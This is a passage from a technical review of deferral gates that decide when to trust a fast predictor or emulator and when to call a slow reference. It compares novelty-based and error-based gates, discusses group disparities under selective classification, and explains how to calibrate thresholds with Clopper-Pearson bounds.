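Direct comparisons inside a running simulation are rare. *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator* (Song, Roh and Park, 2021) tested two rules for switching from an emulator back to the original radiation routine in a Korean weather model. One rule used an extra network to predict the emulator's error in the heating rate, much as Krasnopolsky's team had done. The other used the cloud fraction, the share of a grid cell that cloud covers, as a sign that the emulator might be unreliable. The test cases included extreme floods.

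The learned error prediction worked best in what the team calls passive use, while cloud fraction worked better in active use and gave the lowest error overall. "Passive" and "active" seem to describe how heavily the forecast relies on the original routine. If so, the better rule depended on the number of reference calls, as it does when two risk-coverage curves cross.

Cloud fraction is a physical quantity that the weather model already calculates, and specialists expect it to make radiation harder to emulate. One well-chosen input feature can evidently compete with a network that uses all of them, but the result isn't evidence for similarity gates, because cloud fraction doesn't measure distance from the training data.

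Both rules kept the emulator's 60-fold speed-up. By the $1/d$ limit, a 60-fold speed-up allows a deferral rate of at most 1.7%, even with an instant emulator. The team made up for the extra reference calls by running the radiation calculation less often. The gain in accuracy is therefore the net result of adding reference calls and reducing time resolution.

*Effects of cloud microphysics on the universal performance* (Song and Kim, 2022) later tested the emulator with 14 cloud routines that were not used in its training. In an idealized simulation, its errors were 8.6% to 41.3% larger than with the cloud routine used in training. Compound parameterization reduced the errors by 26.5% to 50.4%. Using the original routine in place of the emulator at randomly chosen grid points would also reduce the errors somewhat, so a comparison with random deferral is needed to judge the rule for choosing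 those points.

### Novelty scores on image classifiers

Most head-to-head evidence comes from image classification. Jaeger's team compared the softmax score with a Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer that they first trained on a large general image collection. They measured AURC on several kinds of test image. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better.

| Training data | Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
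|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | blur, noise and other damage | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | unseen kinds of a known class | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| BREEDS | ordinary | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS | unseen kinds of a known class | 105 | 159 |

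Distance did worse wherever the classifier could still be right. An unfamiliar breed of dog, for example, may look unlike the training photographs and still be recognizable as a dog. Distance did better on two of the three tests with new classes, where every answer on a new image is wrong by definition. For those tests, the team removed ordinary images that the classifier had misclassified, so the results measured only how well each score separated new classes from correct answers.

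None of the published methods beat the simple softmax baselines across all the tests. Earlier comparisons may have understated those baselines. At the usual 32-bit precision, rounding affected 82% of the transformer's softmax scores on CIFAR-10, creating ties among the most confident answers. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the classifier.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, explain why even a flawless novelty test can be a poor gate. The inputs a predictor gets right, which they call its model scope, are not the same as the familiar inputs. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times. If a novelty test counts the images at twice the brightness as novel, it rejects about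 four correct predictions for every wrong one. Counting them as familiar means accepting predictions that are wrong nearly 20% of the time.

The team tested six monitors on two networks with 27 sets of altered or new images, including images manipulated to fool the network. A very good score for novelty detection could make a monitor seem safer than it was, and the monitor that ranked highest on novelty detection was not necessarily the one that caught the most errors. The team also found an easy way to improve a gate, which is to build it without the training examples that the predictor gets wrong. A similarity gate then measures closeness only to past successes, so resembling a known mistake no longer makes an input look safe.

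Novelty tests also do poorly at the narrower task of finding new classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 images from 637 classes that the ImageNet classifier hadn't learned, keeping the photographic style as similar as possible. They tested nine scores on 13 networks. The newer scores reacted more strongly to changes in style than to new classes, and improved very little on softmax. For instance, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but lowered the image's position in two novelty rankings by almost 40%.

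Yang and colleagues trace much of the apparent progress on older benchmarks to how evaluators count errors. In a novelty benchmark, every ordinary image should be accepted, even if the classifier mislabels it. Softmax often gives a mislabeled image low confidence, which lowers its benchmark result. A newer score that accepts the image does better on the benchmark, but a gate using that score would let the wrong answer through.

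Later work on safety monitors has adopted this criticism. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, describes novelty detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

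These findings apply most directly to classifiers. A simulation emulator that outputs only a force or a temperature has no softmax score, so the alternative to a distance gate is usually an ensemble or an error model. The comparison then depends on how much data and computation that alternative needs.

### When similarity wins

The best-known case for similarity gates comes from predicting the properties of molecules. Sheridan and colleagues reported in 2004 that prediction error tracked a molecule's distance to the training molecules. Chemists often want predictions for new families of compounds, so distances vary widely and help predict the error. But two nearly identical molecules can have very different effects on the body, and a distance score can't flag those cases.

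A similarity gate is the better choice when the answer changes smoothly with the input, many inputs are far from the training data, and few reference answers are available for measuring errors. It also works well when novel inputs belong to classes outside the predictor's label set. An error gate is better when most inputs resemble the training data and the mistakes come from ambiguity, a weak predictor or sharp changes in the answer. It needs either a confidence score that ranks likely mistakes well or enough labelled mistakes to train an error model. If neither gate beats random deferral at the planned rate, the budget is better used to improve the predictor.

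### Combining the scores without double counting

The two kinds of score can complement each other. In the ten-input example, a distance limit of 2 defers input 10, and a predicted-error limit of 0.3 defers inputs 4 and 6. The seven remaining answers are all correct, which matches perfect ordering at a coverage of 0.7. Those limits come from looking at which answers were correct, so in practice a designer would have to choose them on a calibration set and check them on other data.

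Adding or multiplying the scores can count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of predictions are wrong overall, or odds of 1 to 9. Half the predictions are wrong for inputs beyond a certain distance, and half are wrong for inputs on which an ensemble disagrees strongly. Each warning alone raises the odds of an error ninefold. If the warnings were independent pieces of evidence, both together would raise the odds to 9 to 1, a 90% chance of error. But if the ensemble disagrees only because the input is far away, the two warnings always appear together and the true chance is still 50%. With a cap on reference calls, a gate that combined the scores this way would send such an input to the reference before an ambiguous one with a 70% chance of error.

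Adding a distance penalty to Franc and Paplham's expected regret carries the same risk, because the regret already grows with distance from the data.

The remedy is to estimate the chance of error from both scores at once. With $s_e$ for the error score and $s_d$ for the distance, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_e s_e + \beta_d s_d,$$

where the developers fit the three $\beta$ values to held-out inputs with known errors. If distance adds nothing once the error score is known, $\beta_d$ comes out near zero. A more flexible model can also learn that distance matters only when the ensemble agrees, as in the case of an input on which every member is confidently wrong. The developers should keep the extra score only if it lowers the selective risk on fresh data at the planned deferral rate.

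The fitted formula is least reliable for inputs further away than any in the held-out data. A separate distance limit can defer those inputs, and the combined score can decide the rest. Both kinds of deferral count toward the same budget. If the distance limit defers 5% of inputs and the combined score defers 20% of the remainder, the total is 24%. A separate distance limit also lets operators see why the system withheld a prediction, an advantage that Hendrickx and colleagues point out for gates of this kind.

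## Why novelty tests fail on rare inputs

Designers sometimes expect a novelty test to catch rare inputs, but rare and novel are different properties. A rare input makes up a very small share of the traffic, while a novel one lies outside the training data. Neither has to be hard, meaning that the predictor is likely to get it wrong. All eight combinations can occur, as these invented examples for a chest X-ray classifier illustrate:

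| Traffic | Training data | Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | familiar | easy | clear scan of healthy lungs |
| common | familiar | hard | faint shadow that could be a scar or an early tumour |
| common | novel | easy | scans from a new machine that adds a white border |
| common | novel | hard | scans from a new machine that blurs fine detail |
| rare | familiar | easy | heart on the right side, with plenty of training examples |
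| rare | familiar | hard | fluid around the lung but no chest tube, with few training examples |
| rare | novel | easy | new type of pacemaker that hides nothing important |
| rare | novel | hard | disease missing from the classifier's list |

A perfect novelty test would defer all four novel kinds, although the classifier classifies two of them correctly. Because the faint shadow and the fluid without a tube are familiar, the test would accept both, even though the classifier gets them wrong. Better novelty detection can't fix those two errors. Real novelty tests also mislabel some inputs as novel or familiar.

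### Sharp changes close to the training data

A similarity gate relies on the answer changing slowly between neighbouring inputs. Suppose a simulator calculates how far a column bends under a load, and the column hardly bends until it buckles at 100 kilonewtons (kN). The training data include loads of 97 and 103 kN, with deflections of 1 and 60 millimetres. A predictor that draws a straight line between them gives about 21 millimetres at 99 kN, where the true answer is still about 1. A prediction at 50 kN might be accurate even if the nearest training example is 10 kN away. The 99 kN prediction would still get the better distance score, because that load is only 2 kN from a training example.

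Hendrickx and colleagues define a perfect gate by the distance between the predictor's answer and the true answer at each input. A gate that compares only inputs uses neither answer, so it can't detect a sharp change in either.

### Features the predictor never learned

Many novelty scores use a classifier's inner-layer features, which separate the classes it was trained on but may not separate a new class from them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of them correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

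To estimate how much of this problem any feature distance could solve, the team trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. Someone building a gate normally has no novel examples to train on. Even this classifier made errors on difficult collections. With the largest network the team tested, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

Even when the useful features are present, they may have little effect on the distance. With 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar inputs averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. Rare inputs that are shifted by 4 in a single feature average 116, which is well within the normal range. If the distance used only that feature, its square would average 17 for the rare inputs, compared with 1 for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation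 of only 1.4 for the familiar ones.

When Li's team kept only the most useful combinations of features, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the novel images to choose those combinations, and the 32 that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect images of textures or of plants and animals.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

A density model learns how probable different inputs are, but deferring the inputs it rates as unlikely can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. For one simplified type of model, the paper proved that this would happen whatever the parameter values. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics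 instead of what the images showed.

One cause is that generative models tend to give simple images high likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. Its score, which corrects the likelihood for complexity, did about as well as the best methods of the time, or better. Without such a correction, a gate might accept an almost blank scan or a reading from a stuck sensor because it is simple.

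A second explanation involves the difference between density and typicality. Imagine drawing $n$ independent numbers $z$ from a standard normal distribution. Their log density is

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{n}{2}\log(2\pi)-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0, but a typical draw has $\lVert z\rVert^2 \approx n$. With 1,000 numbers, draws almost always lie between 29 and 34 units from the centre, although the log density is about 500 higher at the centre. An input at the centre would have the highest possible likelihood and still be very unusual. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, which also flags likelihoods that are too high. This worked in several of the difficult cases, but not all.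 *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a related test, which converts each input into noise with a reversible model and checks whether the result looks like ordinary random noise.

Li's team argue that a more accurate density model wouldn't solve the problem, because novelty depends on the ratio of two densities and the model learns only one of them. In their example, familiar and novel inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The accurate density model gives −2 and 2 the same density, though novel inputs are far more likely to be near 2. Its AUROC is 0.86, while ranking inputs from low to high gives 0.92. A density model can produce that ranking only if its mean is far too low.

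### A few training examples

One nearby training example can make an input look familiar to a novelty test, but the predictor may need hundreds to learn the right answer. If 5 of 10,000 training examples are of a rare kind, getting all five wrong adds only 0.05 percentage points to the training error, so training does little to correct them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* points out that training sets often contain inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A novelty test still counts these inputs as familiar.

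Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, discovered by accident how much the training set affects a novelty score. The test was supposed to flag memos as novel on a document benchmark, but the training data included memos. The AUROC was 0.326, so the score usually ranked memos as more familiar than other documents. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

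The low score came from a mistake in the benchmark, and the classifier had learned to recognize memos well. For a gate, the concern is inputs of a kind that appears in the training data but that the predictor has learned badly. A distance score does not directly measure how well the predictor has learned those inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) studied training sets with a few large classes and many small ones. Existing methods often assigned novel inputs to the large classes and treated inputs from the small classes as novel. A gate with this problem accepts some novel inputs it should defer and calls the reference unnecessarily for some inputs from the small classes.

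### Harmless novelty

Predictors can be right about unfamiliar inputs, as Guérin and colleagues found with brightened photographs. Designers often want this. Li's team note that convolutional networks, for example, are built to handle changes in an object's position within an image. A novelty test that reacts to such changes flags inputs the network was designed to handle.

A novelty test can use up most of the deferral budget on unfamiliar inputs that the predictor handles well. Suppose a hospital can defer 5,000 of its 100,000 scans, and 4,000 of the 100,000 come from a new machine. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of the new machine's scans, deferring them all uses 80% of the budget and prevents 40 errors. That leaves 1,000 reference calls for the other 96,000 scans.

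### Are novelty tests answering the wrong question?

Li's team conclude that detecting novelty with an ordinary classifier is misguided. The designer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a feature distance shows only whether the network's features are unusual, and a confidence score shows only whether the classifier clearly favors one of its known labels.

Confidence scores can flag familiar images as novel and accept novel images as familiar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the correct label is uncertain even though the image is familiar. On these photographs, confidence scores separated familiar images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

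The team also tested the usual fixes:

- **Combining distance and confidence** helped with some networks and collections but gave no consistent improvement.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a set of novel images** improved the detection of most new classes. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose images had changed in style or quality.
- **Measuring epistemic uncertainty** worked less well as the amount of training data grew. More data makes the network surer of its parameters, but new classes can still appear.
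- **Adding a class for "anything else"** worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice.

These results show that novelty detection often fails, but a gate that accepts a novel input isn't always wrong to do so. In one test, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of examples from a second collection. Li's team count these acceptances as errors because the examples come from a different source. But the second collection covers the same task, so many of the model's answers may be right.

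Even a perfect novelty test will accept a rare kind of input if that kind is in the training data. The argument also leaves out this problem, which matters more for rare inputs.

Balachandran responds directly to the paper by Li's team, which describes a limit on what novelty tests can do, and regards his work as complementary. His benchmark error, by contrast, disappeared when he removed the memos, but after correcting it he found a similar limit. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labels separated novel from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no method without those labels did as well.

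Unlike the brightened photographs, novel brain recordings are usually hard to classify, so novelty tests look more useful for them. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), accuracy fell almost to chance on novel recordings, so deferring them prevented many errors. Methods based on generative models were good at finding these recordings, while the classifier's confidence was a better guide to its uncertainty, so the paper recommends using both.

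How well a novelty score works can also depend on how the developers trained the predictor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested novelty scores on 56 networks. The particular pairing of score and network alone accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance, and training methods that made a network more accurate sometimes made novelty detection worse. Developers therefore have to test a score on their own predictor.

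### 100 rare inputs among 100,000

A novelty test may do little to protect rare inputs even if it is much more likely to flag them than common ones. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are rare. The predictor is wrong on 50% of rare inputs and 1% of common ones. The test flags 60% of rare inputs and 5% of common ones, and within each group it is equally likely to flag right and wrong answers.

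| | Rare | Common | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Deferred | 60 | 4,995 | 5,055 |
| Accepted | 40 | 94,905 | 94,945 |
| Errors among accepted answers | 20 | 949 | 969 |
| Selective risk | 50% | 1% | 1.02% |

Although the gate is 12 times as likely to flag a rare input, only 1.2% of its reference calls are for rare inputs. The 5,055 calls prevent about 80 errors, or one for every 63 calls. Calling the reference on the same number of randomly chosen inputs would prevent 53.

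Now suppose the gate flags none of the 100 rare inputs. It then accepts 50 errors among them, and the average selective risk rises from 1.02% to 1.05%. If it flagged all of them, the average would be 1.00%. The average changes so little that a developer who looks only at it can't tell whether the gate flags rare inputs. In a random sample of 10,000 accepted answers, chance would typically shift the measured risk by 0.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between 1.02% and 1.05%. An audit therefore has to sample rare inputs separately.

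Tuning on the average can even favour a gate that accepts every rare input. If a second gate also defers 5,055 inputs, all of them common, and the predictor is wrong on 3% of these, the gate prevents 152 errors. Its average selective risk falls to 0.95%, which is lower than the first gate's.

Chow's rule handles these inputs correctly if the gate's error estimates are accurate. Deferring all 100 rare inputs would prevent 50 errors, or one for every two calls to the reference, so the gate would defer them first. But this would improve the average so little that the improvement may never show up in tuning.

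### Confidence gates and group disparities

A confidence gate looks for likely errors, but it can have the same problem, because a predictor can be confidently wrong about a rare group that was in its training data. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five image and text datasets with tasks in which classifiers tend to rely on a misleading clue.

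One task was to find fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis because they may not have been treated.

Average accuracy on accepted answers rose in all five collections as the gate became stricter, but the group with the lowest accuracy benefited much less. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the gate deferred more inputs. On a language task, deferring half of all inputs raised the lowest group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-lowest group's from 77% to 95%.

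Jones's team explain these results with the margin, which is the predictor's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A gate with threshold $\tau$ accepts right answers with margins of at least $\tau$ and wrong answers with margins of at most $-\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the margins, accuracy on accepted answers is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

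Suppose there are two classes and each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no gate | Accuracy at $\tau=1$ | Coverage at $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Rare, usually right | 0.3 | 62% | 71% | 34% |
| Rare, usually wrong | −0.3 | 38% | 29% | 34% |

For the last group, the gate removes 75% of the right answers but only 61% of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls. The team proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

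A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind the others. Jones's team compared each gate with an imaginary one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall but spreads them across the groups at random. The worst group does at least as well under the real gate at every threshold only if it has many low-confidence answers for the gate to remove. If the error rate is 35% in the worst group and 5% in the others, the share of answers with almost no confidence must be at least seven times as high in the worst group. The real gates usually fell well short of the imaginary one.

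These figures describe accepted answers only, so they suit abstention better than deferral. In the table, the predictor is wrong on 62% of the last group without a gate. At $\tau=1$, the gate accepts wrong answers on 24% of the group and defers 66%. If the reference is always right, the whole system's error rate for that group falls from 62% to 24%, even though accuracy on accepted answers gets worse. The common group gains more in relative terms, with its error rate falling from 16% to 2%. To evaluate a gate that defers, a developer therefore needs each group's coverage and overall error rate as well as its selective risk.

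### Rejection with long-tailed classes

In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem when some classes have few training examples. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, a gate based on Chow's rule did much better on the larger classes than on the tail classes, which have 20 or fewer training images each.

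Their alternative minimizes the balanced error, which gives each group's selective risk the same weight. In the example with 100 rare inputs, the balanced error is (50% + 1%)/2 = 25.5%, which shows that the predictor does badly on rare inputs but not how many of them the gate accepts. If the gate flagged no rare inputs, the balanced error would also be 25.5%, because half of the accepted rare answers would still be wrong.

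Multiplying each group's errors by a fixed weight isn't enough to minimize this measure. The right weight depends on how many inputs from the group the gate accepts, which changes with the gate. If $\eta_y(x)$ is the probability of class $y$, the best gate defers when

$$\max_y \frac{\eta_y(x)}{\alpha_{[y]}} < \sum_y\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{[y]}}-\mu_{[y]}\right)\eta_y(x)-c.$$

Here $[y]$ is the group that class $y$ belongs to, and $\alpha_{[y]}$ is the share of all inputs that are in that group and that the gate accepts, multiplied by the number of groups. $\mu_{[y]}$ adjusts the threshold for each group, and $c$ is the penalty for rejecting an input.

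Suppose there is one large class and one small one. The gate accepts 80% of all inputs from the large class and 5% from the small class, so the values of $\alpha$ are 1.6 and 0.1. Now suppose an input has a 92% probability of belonging to the large class and an 8% probability of belonging to the small one. With a rejection cost of 0.1, Chow's rule accepts the large-class prediction because 92% is above its threshold of 90%. The new rule divides each probability by the $\alpha$ of its class, which gives 0.92/1.6 = 0.575 and 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. If the $\mu$ values are zero, the rule defers the input because the larger of these, 0.8, is below 0.575 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.275.

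Narasimhan's team estimate the weights after training, without retraining the predictor. On ImageNet-LT, the new rule had a lower balanced error than Chow's rule and a smaller gap between large and small classes. The rule still depends on the predictor's class probabilities, which may be poor for classes with few training images. If the predictor gives a rare class a probability close to zero, even a large weight may not help.

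### Triggers for known rare states

If developers know which rare states cause errors, they can write a rule that always sends them to the slow reference. Suppose a rule in the earlier example recognizes 90 of the 100 rare inputs and wrongly flags 100 common ones. Its 190 calls prevent about 46 errors and leave five on rare inputs. That is about one error prevented for every four calls, compared with one for every 63 calls with the novelty test.

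The rule needs a very low false alarm rate to save this many calls. A rate of 0.1% gives the 100 unnecessary calls above, while 5% would give almost 5,000. A trigger therefore works best when the system directly records a variable that identifies the rare state, such as a patient's age or the load on a column. Cloud fraction played a similar role in the Korean weather model.

When no such measurement exists, developers can train a classifier to recognize the rare state. But a learned trigger may work only on inputs like its training examples, as Li's experiment with cups and skyscrapers shows. Neither kind of trigger protects against a rare state that nobody has thought of.

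### Thresholds for each group

A separate threshold for each group lets a designer defer more inputs where the predictor is less accurate. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe work by Fischer, Hammer and Wersing that chooses a threshold for each region of the input space. Finding the best set of thresholds is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. Here the space is the number of inputs that can be deferred, and the value is the improvement in accuracy.

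Using the gate requires knowing which group an input belongs to. In the study by Jones's team, the groups depended partly on the true answer, which isn't available when the classifier is in use. A hospital can set a threshold for patients without a chest tube, but not for patients who have fluid and no tube, because finding the fluid is the classifier's task.

A stricter threshold also can't fix a group where confident answers are usually wrong. For the last group in the margin table, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy on accepted answers from 29% to 19%. The gate should defer every input in such a group to the reference if the reference is reliable and the budget allows it.

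Training the predictor to be similarly accurate across groups addresses the cause. Jones's team used group DRO, which minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The resulting classifiers had similar accuracy across groups, and stricter thresholds then improved accuracy on the worst group too. Group DRO needs group labels during training but not during operation. Lee and colleagues (2021), cited by Narasimhan's team, instead add a training constraint to reduce the gaps between groups. Collecting more rare examples for training can also help.

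### Features chosen for the task

A novelty score works better when its features are closely related to the predictor's errors, as humidity was in the climate model. Developers can choose such features from expert knowledge or the predictor's past errors. Li's results suggest testing the features on several kinds of rare input, because features that help detect one kind can make another harder to detect.

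*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the features that the predictor relies on. The paper studies a network that helps aircraft land by camera and identifies the features that the final part of the network uses. If those features are missing for a new image, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high.

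This check could catch an image with no features the predictor can use, but the right features can be present even when the answer is wrong. A dog activates many of the same features as a cat, and a column just below its buckling load may look much like one just above it. Catching those errors requires an error estimate based on labelled examples of the rare inputs.

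## Setting the threshold and auditing what is accepted

If the designer has set a limit on errors, labelled data can turn that limit into a threshold for the gate. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the labelled data into separate parts for training the predictor, training the gate, calibration and final testing.
2. Run the predictor, the gate and the reference on every calibration input, including the inputs that the gate would accept.
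3. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted calibration inputs, $n$, and the violations among them, $k$. A violation is an accepted answer whose error exceeds the tolerance.
4. Use $k$ and $n$ to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true violation rate.
5. Start with a strict threshold and loosen it step by step. Stop at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the limit, and use the one before it.
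6. Once the system is running, call the reference on a sample of accepted inputs to check that the limit still holds.

Step 4 is needed because the observed rate $k/n$ can fall below the limit by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used language models to judge which of two summaries people would prefer, and aimed for 90% agreement with people on the accepted judgements. They first chose the loosest threshold with less than 10% disagreement on 500 calibration examples. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this met the agreement target only 47.5% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. They then tested an upper bound on the disagreement rate, starting from the strictest threshold, and used a cascade of all three models. This met the agreement target in 90.8% of splits, close to the 90% they had asked for.

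### The Clopper-Pearson bound

If each accepted input has the same chance $p$ of being a violation, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of $p$ at which seeing $k$ or fewer violations would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

*From Deferral to Learning* (2025) proves that the bound equals the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, so statistical software can calculate it directly.

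With no violations, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n=\delta$. For 300 accepted calibration inputs and $\delta = 0.1$,

$$p = 1-0.1^{1/300} \approx 0.0076.$$

The designer can therefore say with 90% confidence that the true violation rate is at most 0.76%. If it were higher, a clean run of 300 would have had a chance of less than 10%. The bound rises quickly once violations appear, as these values from Uddin and colleagues show:

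| Violations | 50 accepted | 100 accepted | 300 accepted | 500 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 15.0% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

A strict limit on the violation rate needs a lot of data, even if the predictor never fails. At 90% confidence, supporting a limit of 20% takes 11 accepted inputs with no violations, a limit of 5% takes 45, 1% takes 230 and 0.1% takes about 2,300.

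### The gate of Uddin, Khider and Bauer

Uddin's team applied this bound to the input-only gate described earlier, which decides whether a single decision tree can stand in for a collection of 1,500 trees. Let $f(x)$ be the predictor's answer, $r(x)$ the reference's and $y$ the truth. An input is safe if

$$|y-f(x)|-|y-r(x)| \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance for extra error. The gate is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that an input is safe. Each of the 35 data sets had 2,000 examples, of which 300 were for calibration and 300 for testing.

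Before looking for a threshold, a designer can check whether any threshold could work. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all inputs is safe, and the gate accepts a share $s$ of the safe inputs and a share $u$ of the unsafe ones. The violation rate among accepted inputs is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)u}{(1-\pi)u+\pi s},$$

which is within a limit $\alpha$ only if

$$\frac{s}{u} \ge \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

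With a limit of 20% and a tolerance of 0.5 units, 66% of inputs were safe, so the gate had to accept safe inputs at no less than 2.1 times the rate of unsafe ones. A gate that accepts 60% of the safe inputs and 25% of the unsafe ones would have a violation rate of 17.7%, which is within the limit. When the tree had to beat the large collection by at least 1 unit, only 16% of inputs were safe and the required ratio rose to 21, so the gate accepted nothing. The required ratio applies to the true rates, so a gate that barely meets it may still fail the test on 300 calibration inputs.

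Coverage varied widely between data sets, which the average does not show. At a tolerance of 0.5 units, the gate accepted about 61% of inputs on 14 data sets and none on the other 21, giving an average of 24%.

The team tried six tolerances on each data set, for a total of 210 combinations. At the 20% limit, the gate accepted something in 66 combinations, and the violation rate on the test inputs exceeded 20% in eight of those, which is 12% of the 66 and 4% of the 210. The guaranteed failure rate of at most 10% applies to all 210, because a gate that accepts nothing can't break the limit. But in many of the combinations where the gate accepted nothing, it never had a realistic chance of accepting anything, so they barely test the guarantee. At the 10% limit, the gate accepted something in 34 combinations and exceeded the limit in seven of them (21%).

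The team's more convincing explanation for the 21% is that, at a strict limit, most of the gates that accept anything are borderline cases, which pass only when their calibration set happens to look good. The team also attributes the 21% partly to the small number of accepted calibration inputs, which makes the bound loose, but a loose bound should make violations rarer. A test set of 300 also adds noise. On 22 other data sets, with subjects such as housing and air quality, the gate exceeded the 20% limit in only one of 38 cases.

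An alternative method did much worse. It predicted the size of the extra error, added a safety margin, and accepted the input if the total was within the tolerance. The margin was large enough for 80% of all inputs, but the gate accepted mainly inputs with low predicted errors, and many of those predictions were underestimates. The method exceeded the 20% limit in 56% of cases, and in 72% with a more flexible error model.

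### The order of the tests

Uddin's team test the candidate thresholds from loosest to strictest and use the first one that passes. They cite the principle of fixed-sequence testing to claim that this needs no correction for multiple tests, but the principle doesn't cover their search.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed-sequence testing. The designer orders the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, usually with the safest first, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The search can accept a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its single test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Uddin's search continues after each failure, so every threshold that breaks the limit has its own chance to pass by luck.

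*Learn then Test* describes the rule as stopping "upon the first acceptance", which is easy to misread. The accepted hypothesis is that the risk is too high, so acceptance means the threshold has failed.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose the score is useless and just over 20% of inputs are violations at every threshold. With a limit of 20% and $\delta = 0.1$, the gate should accept nothing at least 90% of the time. Consider three thresholds that accept 11, 18 and 25 calibration inputs:

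| Accepted inputs | Most violations that still pass | Chance that this threshold passes | Chance that this or a stricter one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 18 | 1 | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| 25 | 2 | 9.8% | 16.7% |

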